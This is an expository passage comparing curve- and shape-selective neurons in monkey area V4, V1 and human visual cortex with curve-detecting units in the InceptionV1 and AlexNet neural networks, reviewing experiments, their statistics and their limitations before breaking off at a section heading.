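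Pasupathy and Connor also tested whether the apparent shape tuning could come from a hot spot, a patch of the receptive field where any light excites the cell. A shape with a projection at the lower left could then excite the cell just by covering that patch. They moved shapes around the receptive fields of 33 cells, in some cases to 25 positions. The strength of the response changed with position, but in every cell the shape with the preferred fragment produced the strongest response. This rules out a simple hot spot, but tuning could still vary across the receptive field. The test used only a few shapes per cell and fairly coarse steps, so a cell's preferred curvature could change from one part of the field to another without changing which of those shapes excited it most.

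The stimuli also confounded a curve's position on the shape with the direction it pointed. Nearly all the curves pointed directly away from the shape's centre or towards it, so an outward curve at the lower left also pointed to the lower left. This matters for the comparison with InceptionV1, whose curve units differ in the orientation of the curve, not in its place on an object. In 29 cells that preferred sharp points, Pasupathy and Connor used teardrops and varied the direction of the tip separately from its sideways offset. In 23 of these cells, turning the tip one way moved the best offset the other way, which kept the tip at roughly the same place on the shape. Most of these cells are therefore sensitive to position relative to the object, at least for sharp points.

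### Could spatial frequency explain the tuning?

Any image can be written as a sum of striped patterns that differ in orientation, spacing and phase (where the stripes fall). The power spectrum gives the strength of each pattern but not its phase. In 2006 David, Hayden and Gallant proposed that a V4 cell's response is a weighted sum over this spectrum, a description called the spectral receptive field. If they were right, curvature tuning would be a side effect of preferences for certain orientations and spacings, similar to those of V1 cells.

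Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, tested the idea on the 109 cells from 2001. Rotating a shape by 180° leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so a cell tuned only to the spectrum should respond equally to both orientations. The curvature model predicts a large difference. For the lower-left cell and the three-pointed shape, the rotation moves the points to 180°, 315° and 45°, and the predicted response falls from 0.99k to 0.18k. For most cells, the recorded responses to a shape and its 180° rotation were no more similar than those to the same shape at two other orientations. In one cell, responses to the shapes and to their 180° rotations were negatively correlated, at −0.39.

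Oleskiw and colleagues also fitted both models to 75% of the shapes and tested them on the rest. The extended curvature model predicted the new responses better in 77 of the 109 cells, although it had only nine parameters and the spectral model had 153. In one cell, the spectral model explained 54% of the variance and the curvature model only 20%. That cell responded best to horizontally elongated shapes, and the other cells that suited the spectral model also seemed to be selective for orientation.

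The rotation test is convincing because it does not depend on how well anyone fitted either model. The comparison of model fits is less neutral, since Pasupathy helped to design the shapes to vary in curvature. Together the tests rule out the spectral account for most of these cells, but they do not show that the cells compute curvature itself. Oleskiw and colleagues point out that a 2007 model by Cadieu and others explains a similar amount of the variance by combining short oriented segments, without explicitly representing curvature or the object's centre. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation of 2D Shape* (Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos, 2012) reports an average accuracy of 83% for a model that computes curvature with end-stopped cells built from simple and complex cells. The angular-position-and-curvature model summarises what the cells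 respond to, and several mechanisms could produce the same responses.

The model's assumption that one stretch of contour determines the response is also open to question. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, refitted the 2001 recordings without it. In their fits, cells combine several parts of a shape from across the whole receptive field, and parts that inhibit the cell contribute about as much as parts that excite it. Pasupathy and Connor had already added a second peak, positive or negative, to their model. This significantly improved the fit in 80 cells, but the median correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.64. The 2023 model was far more flexible, with over 14,000 possible weights to fit to at most 366 responses per cell, so Mehrani and Tsotsos had to favor solutions with few non-zero weights. They propose testing cells with new shapes from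 which one part can be removed without altering the curvature of the others. Distant parts of the outline do seem to matter, but without that experiment it is hard to say how much.

### Rebuilding shapes from many cells

If each cell responds to one part of an outline, the cells together should represent the whole outline. Pasupathy and Connor (2002), in *Population coding of shape in area V4*, tested this with the same 109 cells and 49 basic shapes. For each shape they calculated a surface over position and curvature, equivalent to

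S(θ, c) = Σⱼ rⱼ · G(θ − θⱼ, c − cⱼ) / Σⱼ G(θ − θⱼ, c − cⱼ)

where rⱼ is the response of cell j to the shape, θⱼ and cⱼ are the position and curvature that the cell prefers, and G is a Gaussian that spreads each cell's contribution over nearby values. Dividing by the second sum helps to correct for preferences that happen to be common in the sample. A peak in S means that cells preferring a certain curvature at a certain position were firing strongly.

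The surfaces had between three and eight peaks, mostly where the shape had a prominent point, bulge or dent. For a shape like a squashed raindrop, there were peaks for the sharp tip at the top, the rounded corners on both sides, the dents between them and the broad curve at the bottom. The peak for the broad curve indicated a curvature of 0.25, which was sharper than the actual value of about 0.08. Across the 49 shapes, the median error was 0.07 in curvature and 4 degrees in position, and outlines redrawn from the peaks were recognisable.

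The result is less independent of the earlier one than it looks, because Pasupathy and Connor had estimated each cell's preferences from its responses to these same shapes. The error also measures the distance from each peak to the nearest point on the true outline, so a feature that produced no peak would not increase the error. Finally, the 109 recorded cells covered the possible positions unevenly, and the published surfaces use a hypothetical population of 872, which Pasupathy and Connor made by adding seven rotated copies of each cell. Adding the copies assumes that V4 contains the same curvature preferences at every angle, much like the rotated family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, so the enlarged population cannot be evidence for such a family. The real cells provide better evidence, since their preferred positions did not differ significantly from an even spread around the circle.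 Pasupathy and Connor also report qualitatively similar surfaces without the copies.

The reconstruction shows that the cells' preferences for parts of a shape are consistent enough to combine. If each cell had responded to whole shapes in its own way, the sums would have been flat or noisy. The reconstruction doesn't show whether later areas combine the signals this way.

### Textures and natural contours

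All these silhouettes had a single uniform colour and no internal detail, so they could reveal nothing about surfaces. Machida, Shishikura and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4*, analysed recordings from two anaesthetised macaques that included both silhouettes and the natural image patches they came from. The patches were small pieces of photographs in which people had traced the outlines of objects. Machida and colleagues measured four properties of each contour:

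- Closure is how far the contour surrounds the centre of the cell's receptive field. They drew 100 lines outwards from the centre and counted the share that hit the contour.
- Curvature is one divided by the radius of a circle fitted to a stretch of contour, with its sign depending on which side the object is.
- Symmetry compares the two halves of the contour on either side of a midline.
- Orientation is the average direction of the contour inside the receptive field.

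Many cells were significantly tuned to two or more of these properties. Many fired strongly to sharply curved contours that wrapped around the centre of the receptive field. In most cells, the response carried a similar amount of information about each property, which suggests that curvature has no special status. The properties could easily occur together in natural scenes, so tuning to one might be mistaken for tuning to another. The patches reduce this risk because closure and curvature were almost completely uncorrelated in them.

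When Machida and colleagues arranged the cells by the similarity of their responses, the main axis reflected how strongly cells preferred several contour properties at once. The second axis reflected their preference for natural patches over silhouettes, which suggests that surface texture also affects their responses. A test with silhouettes therefore captures only part of what drives V4 cells. The monkeys were anaesthetised, unlike those in the experiments with closed shapes, so the images may not explain all the differences between the two sets of results.

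### Firing for one feature, falling silent for another

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that many V4 cells fire at a moderate rate even when the screen is grey, fire faster for one feature, and drop below this resting rate for another. A detector in the ordinary sense is quiet until its feature appears.

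The study recorded 394 V4 cells in two macaques, which viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different photographs and other naturalistic images per session. No animal can look at enough images to find those that most excite and most suppress each cell, so the researchers fitted a "digital twin", a network that predicts each recorded cell's response to new images. They kept the 205 cells whose predicted and real responses had a correlation above 0.4, and calculated how each would respond to 1.2 million photographs. By their criterion, 168 of the 205 had graded responses instead of firing strongly to only a few images. They also used the network to generate images that would excite or suppress each cell as much as possible.

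The exciting images for these cells contained curved contours, textures, colour combinations, eye-like patterns and branching structures. The suppressing images were just as coherent, but some showed a different arrangement of contours and others a contrasting texture or different colours. A V4 cell's response depended on how closely an image resembled both its exciting and its suppressing images. Together, these similarities explained on average 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of the graded cells, compared with 4% when random images replaced the exciting and suppressing ones.

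Two checks suggest that the suppressing features are not artifacts of the twins. Karantzas and colleagues tested the predictions on 150 photographs that they had held back from the fit. For the graded cells, the photograph with the lowest predicted response tended to push the real cell below its resting rate. The predictions of a second model, which had a different architecture and was trained only on the recordings, matched the twins' predictions about which images were exciting and suppressing. The selection of cells is a more serious concern, because the twins for V4 were built on a network trained to classify photographs, and nearly half of the V4 cells failed the test of accuracy. The results may therefore be missing cells whose preferences such a network captures poorly, which could bias a comparison of features in brains and networks.

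Opposing curves also inhibit the curve units of InceptionV1. But rectification sets negative values to zero, so later layers receive the same zero from a curve unit whether the image contains an opposing curve or nothing of interest. A V4 cell with a high resting rate can signal an opposing curve by firing below that rate.

### Curve detectors among other cells

Some V4 cells fit the term "curve detector" well, such as the 1999 cell that responded to curves pointing to the lower right but not to sharp angles, and a cell from 2001 that preferred a broad bulge at the top of a shape. The rotation test also supports the label, since it shows that most of the cells tested don't merely respond to the orientations and stripe widths that a curve contains.

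For many of the others, "boundary-fragment cell" would be more accurate. Their preferred curvatures range from dents through gentle bulges to sharp points, with a bias towards sharp points. The lower-left cell responded more to a sharp projection than to a rounded one, unlike InceptionV1's curve units. Many V4 cells do more than detect a curve, because their responses also depend on where the fragment lies on the object and what adjoins it. To fit the results with photographs, the description would also need to include closure, texture, colour and features that suppress the cell.

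These recordings do not show what proportion of V4 cells are curve detectors in the narrow sense. The closest figure is that a third of 152 cells had a clear peak for isolated contours, but that third includes cells tuned to corners.

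## Are curve-selective cells grouped together, and do they occur outside monkey V4?

The electrode recordings from V4 don't establish how common curve cells are. They also show little about how the cortex arranges these cells, because an electrode picks up only one or a few cells at a time. Two imaging methods help with both questions.

In two-photon calcium imaging, researchers use a virus to make nerve cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells fire, then scan the tissue with a laser microscope. They can follow hundreds of neighbouring cells at once, but only in the top few hundred micrometres of cortex and too slowly to count individual electrical pulses.

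In intrinsic optical imaging, a camera records red light reflected from exposed cortex. The amount of reflected light changes by a few hundredths of a percent as blood flow responds to neural activity. The image can cover more than a centimetre of cortex, but each pixel combines the activity of many cells.

### Clusters of curve cells and corner cells

In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021) used two-photon imaging on two awake macaques. They first scanned a 3.4-millimetre-wide area of V4 at low magnification while the monkeys viewed thin drawn bars, corners and arcs. Some patches responded more to arcs than to the other shapes, and others more to corners. In each monkey, they then zoomed in on a 0.85-millimetre-wide site that included both kinds of patch. They measured 535 cells in all.

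To express how strongly a cell favours curves, they calculated a curve selectivity index:

I = (R_curve − R_other) / (R_curve + R_other)

Here R_curve is the cell's strongest response to any arc, and R_other is its strongest response to any bar or corner. An index of 0 means the two are equal. An index of 0.2 means the best arc drove the cell 1.5 times as strongly as the best bar or corner, since (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1) = 0.2. Of the 535 cells, 105 exceeded 0.2, and 74 of those had a statistically significant preference for curves. On the matching index for corners, 156 cells exceeded 0.2, and 120 of those had a significant preference for corners.

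By this standard, about 14% of the cells were curve detectors in the narrow sense, and 22% were corner detectors. These shares are probably lower across V4 as a whole, because the researchers chose sites where they expected to find such cells. Only eight cells significantly preferred bars to curves and corners, far fewer than electrode studies suggest. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of sites.

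Cells less than about 300 micrometres apart tended to have similar tuning. Curve-selective and corner-selective cells were clustered in different parts of each site.

Jiang and colleagues found that the cells most selective for arcs responded only weakly to Π-shapes, which are short chains of straight sides taken from a hexagon. Π-shapes follow almost the same path as an arc but have kinks instead of a smooth bend. The weak response suggests that smoothness matters, and that these cells don't simply respond to any shape that combines several orientations.

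The toy arch detector described earlier, which checks the contour's direction at three points, would fail this control because a Π-shape can have the same rising side, flat top and falling side as an arch. A detector that passes must check the direction at more points or be inhibited by kinks.

Across all cells, the preference for arcs over Π-shapes correlated at 0.72 with the preference for arcs over corners. This correlation is probably inflated, because both preferences are calculated from the same response to arcs and would correlate somewhat even if a cell's responses to corners and Π-shapes were unrelated. The weak responses of individual curve cells to Π-shapes are better evidence.

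### Curvature domains

Two studies from 2020 mapped wider stretches of V4 in anaesthetised macaques. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) used optical imaging on seven hemispheres while drifting circles or triangles filled the screen. The patches that preferred circles averaged 518 micrometres across and covered 12% of the exposed V4 surface. Comparing half-circles with straight lines produced a similar map, so the patches don't depend on the shape being closed. The imaging showed no such patches in V1 or V2.

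They then used two-photon imaging in two of the hemispheres to record 1,923 cells inside and outside these "curvature domains". They tested whether each cell responded more to some orientations of a half-circle than to others, and whether it responded more to a full circle than to a partial one.

| Cell's preference | Inside the domains (788 cells) | Outside (1,135 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Full circles | 25.6% | 7.3% |
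| Certain curve orientations | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Both | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Neither | 40.9% | 79.2% |

Circle cells tended to lie near other circle cells. Cells that preferred similar curve orientations also lay close together, in subdomains about 360 micrometres wide. The average response of the circle cells rose roughly linearly with arc length, but that of the curve-orientation cells did not.

These labels come from comparing curved shapes with each other, so they don't show on their own that a cell prefers curves to lines or corners. Cells in these domains also responded to triangles, about half as strongly as to their preferred curved shapes, and immediate neighbours often differed in which other shapes excited them.

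In *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (2020), Hu, Song and colleagues imaged V4 in three hemispheres while presenting curved gratings, whose stripes follow part of an ellipse. Patches that responded more strongly to curved than to straight gratings averaged 434 micrometres across. In one hemisphere, they also tested a curved grating cut into 64 pieces and shuffled, which preserved the local orientations but not the curves. This shuffled grating produced no structured map.

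Within the patches, curves of the same orientation produced similar maps whether they were slight or sharp. Opposite curves, such as upward and downward ones, activated largely separate spots, with about 22% of pixels responding to both. Hu and colleagues also traced paths across the cortex along which the preferred stimulus changed from straight lines to slight and then sharp curves. They propose that V4 contains repeating modules that each represent a range of curvatures and orientations. Some domains had no such progression, so the proposal is tentative.

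Reviewers of *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* asked whether end-stopped cells or preferences for stimulus size could explain the maps. The published article includes an end-stopping map that only partly overlaps the curvature map.

The three studies agree that V4 groups curve-preferring cells into patches roughly a third to half a millimetre wide. They found this with different stimuli, and in both awake and anaesthetised animals, so the grouping itself is well supported. They differ on several details:

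- **Corners.** Jiang and colleagues found distinct clusters of corner cells. Tang and colleagues found only weak, diffuse patches for triangles and angles, and no map of angle orientation.
- **Straight lines.** In the maps by Tang and colleagues, curvature domains overlapped with orientation domains less than chance would predict. Hu and colleagues report an overlap of 43%. The two results may be compatible, because 43% is a raw share, and orientation domains that cover much of the surface will overlap with any other patches to some extent.
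- **Smoothness.** Tang and colleagues show ten neighbouring circle cells in detail, and six of them responded well to hexagons. The curve cells that Jiang and colleagues tested with Π-shapes seem to be stricter. A hexagon is closed and roughly round, so circle cells may respond to its overall shape despite the kinks.

### Does V4 cover every curve orientation?

V4 seems to represent curves at a range of orientations, much like the ten rotated curve units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Tang and colleagues found cells that preferred widely different curve orientations, and each of the four orientations that Hu and colleagues tested produced its own pattern of activity.

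It is less clear how evenly the cells' preferred orientations cover the circle. Both groups, like Jiang and colleagues, rotated their curves in steps of 45 degrees or more, while ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart. Steps this coarse could easily miss gaps like those in 3b. The maps also show where cells with each preference lie, but not how many there are. We can't assume even coverage, because V4 devotes more of its surface to horizontal and vertical lines than to oblique ones. Pasupathy and Connor found a roughly even spread for the position of a fragment on a shape, not for the orientation of a curve.

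This clustering has no counterpart in InceptionV1, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their weights does not change the network's output. Clustering is therefore not evidence for or against a shared feature, but it does suggest that curvature is a property by which V4 is organised, not just one that experimenters happened to test.

Circle cells and curve-orientation cells lie side by side in V4, whereas InceptionV1's circle detectors are in later layers than the curve detectors that feed into them. A single cortical area may therefore contain features that the network separates into successive layers.

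### Curve cells in V1 and V2

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, found curve cells in V1, much earlier in the visual pathway than V4, which argues against a simple sequence from edges to curves. They used two-photon imaging in two awake macaques and showed one of them 9,500 images and the other 4,605, including bars, edges, gratings, arcs, corners and crosses at several positions. Their lead author, Shiming Tang, is also the senior author of the study by Jiang and colleagues.

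The researchers counted a cell as curve-selective only if every image that drove it above half its maximum response contained a curve. Of about 1,580 cells, 110 (7%) met this standard. On average, the best curve for each of these cells drove it more than four times as strongly as the best bar, edge or grating. Since the bars came in several lengths, a simple preference for short lines cannot explain the difference. Another 170 cells were selective for corners.

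One V1 cell that responded to the edge of a black disc was tested in more detail. It responded weakly to straight edges, somewhat better to angled edges, and almost fully to a smooth curve. A tiny bump or dent in the curve almost eliminated the response. This result resembles the Π-shape control, but it comes from a single cell.

Tang, Lee and colleagues also report that nearly half of the V1 cells preferred complex patterns to simple oriented ones. That figure is less secure because the first monkey saw 7,900 complex patterns but only 1,600 simple ones, each five or six times, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The fourfold preference of the curve-selective cells is too large to be explained this way, and nearly all of those cells passed a strict test of reliability across repeated trials.

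Other evidence makes V1 look more conventional. The review *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* reports that the same set of natural images revealed a preference for straight contours in V1 and for curved ones in V4. The choice of cells may account for some of the disagreement. Tang, Lee and colleagues imaged only the upper layers of V1, where the cells are densely packed and hard to isolate with electrodes, which could also miss cells that respond to very few images. Another two-photon study, *Plaid Detectors in Macaque V1 Revealed by Two-Photon Calcium Imaging* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), found cells in the same layers that respond strongly to crossed stripes but are not selective for orientation.

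V1 could contain curve cells even though it lacks curvature domains, because an optical signal that averages over neighbouring cells would miss curve cells scattered among others. V4 may therefore be the first area to group curve cells, but not the first to contain them. This would still fit the parallel with InceptionV1, which has tiny curve detectors two layers before the full ones in 3b. The V1 cells are also much more local than most V4 cells. Their receptive fields were only 0.5 to 0.8 degrees wide, and in the cells tested most closely, moving the preferred pattern by 0.2 degrees changed the response.

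The evidence for V2 is thinner. Tang and colleagues (2020) cite earlier recordings of curve-preferring cells there, but found no curvature domains in their own optical maps. Jiang and colleagues point to V2 cells that respond to combinations of orientations and suggest that corner selectivity might arise from them. Neither observation shows whether V2 cells distinguish a smooth arc from an angular version of it, as some V4 cells do.

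### Brain scans of monkeys and humans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood supply across the whole brain, in small blocks of tissue called voxels that each hold many thousands of cells. In macaques, *Curvature-processing network in macaque visual cortex* (2014) reports three areas that responded more to curved than to straight-edged images. One was in V4, one towards the back of IT and one near its front. Responses to curvature became more complex from V4 to the front of IT, and the areas were close to known face-processing areas.

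Yue, Robert and Ungerleider (2020), in *Curvature processing in human visual cortical areas*, looked for a similar network in 15 people. They compared round objects and arrays of spheres with straight-edged objects and arrays of pyramids. The curved images produced stronger responses in parts of V3, V4, the lateral occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Some of these regions overlapped with face-selective areas. In the left hemisphere, the fusiform curvature region covered about 59% of the fusiform face area.

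They also measured the curvature of their images with a bank of bent Gabor filters. Across the eight image categories, this measure correlated with responses in left V3 and V4 (0.73 to 0.87), but not significantly with responses in the fusiform region. Faces produced the largest fusiform responses, though they had only moderate curvature on this measure. So a region can respond more to round things than to angular ones even if the amount of curvature doesn't explain its activity.

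"Curvature" can also mean different things in different scanning studies. *Quantifying the role of perceived curvature* compared people's curvature ratings of nearly 28,000 photographs with two computed measures. The ratings correlated with the computed measures at only 0.27 and 0.30, and the two measures correlated with each other at 0.22. The ratings generally explained more of the activity in higher visual areas than the computed measures did.

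Zamboni, Watson and colleagues (2025) used a finer scan in *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T*. They showed five people concentric circles and concentric rounded squares while measuring blood volume in V4. Preferences for the two patterns alternated in stripes across the cortical surface, which the researchers describe as the first evidence of curvature domains in human V4.

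They also call the work preliminary, with good reason. Their voxels were 1.2 millimetres wide, more than twice the width of a typical macaque domain, so domains of that size would blur together. Circles and rounded squares also differ in the orientation of their contours at many points in the visual field, so patches that respond most to straight lines at certain orientations could contribute to the stripes.

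Even much smaller voxels would not reveal the tuning of single cells. A voxel may respond more to circles because a few of its cells respond only to circles, or because thousands of broadly tuned cells each respond slightly more to them. The scans can't distinguish between these possibilities, though they make it plausible that human V4 contains curve detectors like those in macaques.

### Cats and other animals

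In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel described end-stopped cells in two areas beyond the cat's primary visual cortex. Dobbins, Zucker and Cynader argued in 1987 that end-stopped cells could help to calculate curvature, because a long straight line extends into the regions that suppress such a cell, while a curve can bend away from them. However, Tang, Lee and colleagues note that the curvature-tuned cells in this earlier work could respond just as well to a short bar as to a curve. Such cells could contribute to curve detection without being selective for curves.

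The imaging studies that tested individual cells with both curves and corners all used macaques, so they cannot show whether curve-selective cells are widespread among animals or particular to some groups. Finding out would require recording from single cells in rodents, birds and more distantly related animals while the animals view smooth arcs, short bars and angular copies of the arcs.

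## Do network units and V4 cells respond alike to the same images?

Physiologists have mostly tested V4 cells with gratings and silhouettes, while the work on InceptionV1 used photographs and drawn arcs. Showing a network the same images that were shown to monkeys allows a direct comparison. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) did this with the silhouettes from Pasupathy and Connor's 2001 study. The paper calls the approach artiphysiology because it treats each unit like a cell recorded with an electrode.

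### The V4 shape test in AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet, the 2012 network that made the first large gains in recognising objects in photographs. It has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. They counted 22,096 units, leaving out copies of the same unit at other positions. They counted a unit separately before and after steps such as rectification and pooling, so there are only 10,568 distinct sets of weights. More than four-fifths of the 22,096 units are in the last three layers, so figures for the whole network mostly describe those layers.

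The test used 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, making 362 white-on-black images. AlexNet had trained only on photographs, and 13% of its units responded to none of the shapes, while 7% responded to just one. Pospisil and colleagues excluded units whose responses were more or less sparse than those of the recorded V4 cells, and fitted the angular-position-and-curvature model to the rest.

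The model fitted many units well. Unit 113 in Conv2 responded most strongly to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and the model's predictions correlated with its responses at 0.78. For the best-fitted V4 cell, the correlation was 0.80. The median correlation was somewhat higher in layers from Conv2 onwards than in V4, but this comparison favours the network because only the cells' responses are noisy. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

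A model with adjustable parameters might fit almost any set of responses, so Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes. The correlation then fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. They also tested an untrained network with random weights, in which 14% of units had correlations above 0.5 but none reached the top of the range found in V4 or the trained network. Training therefore matters a great deal, but a moderately good fit can arise without it, so such a fit is weak evidence of a shared feature.

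### Moving the shapes

V4 cells largely keep their preferences among shapes when the shapes move within the receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this translation invariance as

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ lists the responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. TI is 1 if the pattern of preferences is the same everywhere, even if the responses weaken towards the edge of the field. It is 0 if the preferences at different positions are unrelated.

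Positions where the unit hardly responds have little effect on TI. Suppose the responses have a standard deviation of 10 at two positions and 1 at a third. If the responses at the first two positions are perfectly correlated and those at the third are uncorrelated with both, the average of the three pairwise correlations is 0.33, but TI is 100 / (100 + 10 + 10) ≈ 0.83.

Unit 113 in Conv2 did poorly on this test. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its shape preferences had almost nothing in common with those at the centre. Its responses to centred shapes alone would have suggested an excellent match to a V4 cell.

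TI rose with depth. Only the four deepest layers, Conv5 to FC8, had median TIs close to or above the median for 39 V4 cells that El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy recorded for a 2016 study. Convolution and pooling alone do not explain this, because the untrained network has both, yet its fully connected units very rarely reached the median TI of the same layers after training.

Pospisil and colleagues combined the two measures to find the units most like V4 cells. They plotted 100 randomly chosen units from each of two layers, Conv2 and FC7. Most of the Conv2 units were far from ideal V4 behaviour, while many of the FC7 units scored better than the average V4 cell. The best unit in the network, number 3591 in FC7, had a model correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The highest V4 values were 0.80 and 0.97, though they came from different cells in different studies.

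A unit could score high on both measures without registering where a fragment lies on an object. Position and direction go together in most of these silhouettes, so a unit that responds to upward-pointing bulges anywhere in its receptive field would fit the model and tolerate shifts without any information about the object's centre. Pasupathy and Connor's teardrop test could distinguish such a unit from one that registers position in networks too.

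### What the best photographs revealed

Pospisil and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring units in each layer from Conv2 to FC8 and searched 50,000 photographs for the ones that excited or suppressed each unit most. They also traced the responses back through the network to see which parts of each photograph had caused them. The table gives some examples.

| Unit | Model correlation | TI | Most exciting photographs |
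|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, 113 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3, 156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Conv3, 334 | 0.73 | 0.74 | Round objects of many kinds |
| Conv5, 144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| FC7, 3591 | 0.77 | 0.91 | Starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears |

Unit 113 turned out to be mainly an orientation detector. The silhouettes it responded to most strongly had a long edge running up to the point at the upper left, and it was responding to that edge. Other high-scoring units in Conv2 responded to textures as readily as to object outlines. One responded strongly to a bedspread and a chair cushion.

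The results from Conv3 to Conv5 were more encouraging, because many of the high-scoring units did respond to parts of object outlines. Some responded to whole circles, which in the model corresponds to cells with a preferred curvature but almost no preferred position.

The good scores in the fully connected layers were misleading in a different way. Each unit in FC8 stands for one of the thousand categories, and the ten that best fitted the V4 pattern included the units for red wolf, kit fox, golf ball and ping-pong ball. A wolf unit responds to silhouettes with a dent between two points that look a little like ears. But on average, the best photograph drove the ten FC8 units more than eight times as strongly as the best silhouette, compared with about twice as strongly for units in Conv2 to Conv4. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the deep units respond to many properties that go with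 a category, including texture and colour as well as outline.

They therefore recommend units in Conv3 to Conv5 as models of V4, although deeper units score higher on their measures. The choice is sensible, but it depends on their own interpretation of the photographs for ten units per layer.

The same problem could affect the recordings from monkeys. If the unit for "red wolf" can pass a curvature test, so could a V4 cell that mainly responds to the texture or colour of an object that matters to the monkey. Pospisil and colleagues raise this possibility and say that ruling it out would take longer recordings with richer images.

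### Matching one unit to one cell

The comparison so far used the curvature model to describe both units and cells. Pospisil and colleagues also compared them directly, by finding the AlexNet unit whose responses best matched those of each of the 109 V4 cells. With 22,096 candidates, some unit will match any cell fairly well by chance, so they chose the unit using four-fifths of the data and measured the match on the remaining fifth. They repeated this 50 times with different splits and tested the curvature model in the same way.

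The two methods performed about equally well. The curvature model predicted 56 cells better and a network unit predicted 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 cells, which split 11 to 10. The methods also seem to capture much the same part of each cell's response. After the researchers removed what the curvature model explained, the best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the curvature model on the original responses.

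A single unit thus predicts a V4 cell's responses about as well as a five-parameter formula does. The unit has the advantage of working on any image, whereas someone must measure the outline before using the formula. But the result doesn't establish that any particular unit and cell detect the same feature, since the 362 silhouettes vary in little except outline, and the unit and cell might respond differently to photographs.

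Researchers could get around superposition by matching V4 cells to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of to single units. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses these autoencoders to link a vision model with brain data. For the curve family, the obvious experiment would be to compare V4 cells with InceptionV1's ten curve units and the extra curve features that Gorton found in that network. Pospisil and colleagues could not have done this, because they worked with AlexNet and published two years before *Curve Detectors*.

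### Solid shapes

Most objects a monkey sees are solid, unlike flat silhouettes. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) tested whether V4 cells prefer shapes that look three-dimensional, then tested AlexNet for the same preference.

They began each recording with 80 random shapes made of smoothly joined limbs, shaded to look solid. A computer then "bred" new shapes from those that had excited the cell most, changing them slightly in each generation. Some of the successful shapes also appeared as flat silhouettes with the same outline, either bright or dark. To compare the responses, Srinath and colleagues used the index

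SP = (R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

where R_solid and R_flat are the summed responses to the solid and flat versions. An SP of 0.5 means that the solid versions drove the cell twice as strongly. Of 143 V4 cells, 94 had an index above zero.

This preference could be for shading or a certain contrast rather than solidity. In 11 solid-preferring cells, it persisted on average across a wide range of contrasts. In another test of 11 cells, it also persisted on average in random-dot stereograms, where the only depth cue is a small difference between the two eyes' images.

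Srinath and colleagues then searched for AlexNet units that responded like individual V4 cells to the same shapes. The best matches were in the third layer. When they bred shapes for 376 units in that layer, the units' solid preferences averaged 0.15 and were distributed much like those of the V4 cells. Individual units preferred particular parts, such as a shaft tilted to the right or a thin hook near the top.

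This supports the choice of middle layers as the counterpart of V4. *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces* also finds, using a different kind of image, that AlexNet's lower layers resemble V1 and its intermediate layers resemble V4. But similar distributions are a looser match than similar units, because an index that runs only from −1 to 1, with most values near the middle, could easily have a similar spread in two systems for different reasons. The stereogram test also can't be run on AlexNet, which receives a single image rather than one for each eye. The network's preference might depend entirely on shading, while the preference in at least some V4 cells does not.

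Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning*, used a digital twin of V4, a model that Wang and others had fitted to calcium imaging from three macaques, to predict the activity of 3,048 small patches of cortex, each containing about 100 cells. Patches that preferred outline shapes to textures tended to prefer solid shapes to flat ones, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between the two preferences. If this holds in real cells, tuning to curved outlines may be part of a broader preference for the shape of surfaces. But the preference for solid shapes was less stable than Srinath and colleagues' results suggest. About 26% of the patches switched between preferring solid and preferring flat shapes when the solid shapes had a surface texture as well as shading.

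### Images made for a V4 site

All these comparisons use images that somebody chose or drew, but researchers can also let a network design them. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to model sites in V4 (places where an electrode records). They had a computer adjust an image's pixels to change the activity the network predicted, then showed the finished image to the monkey. Some images made the targeted sites fire more than they naturally do. Others aimed to control a whole population, for instance by activating some sites and not others. These worked better than earlier methods, but imperfectly.

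This is a harder test than predicting responses to more silhouettes, because the images are unlike anything used to build the model. If the network had relied on accidental features of photographs, many of the new images should have failed to produce the predicted responses. Success means that the network contains information about what drives a V4 site, but a single unit need not match a single cell, because the prediction for a site can combine many units.

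### Combing

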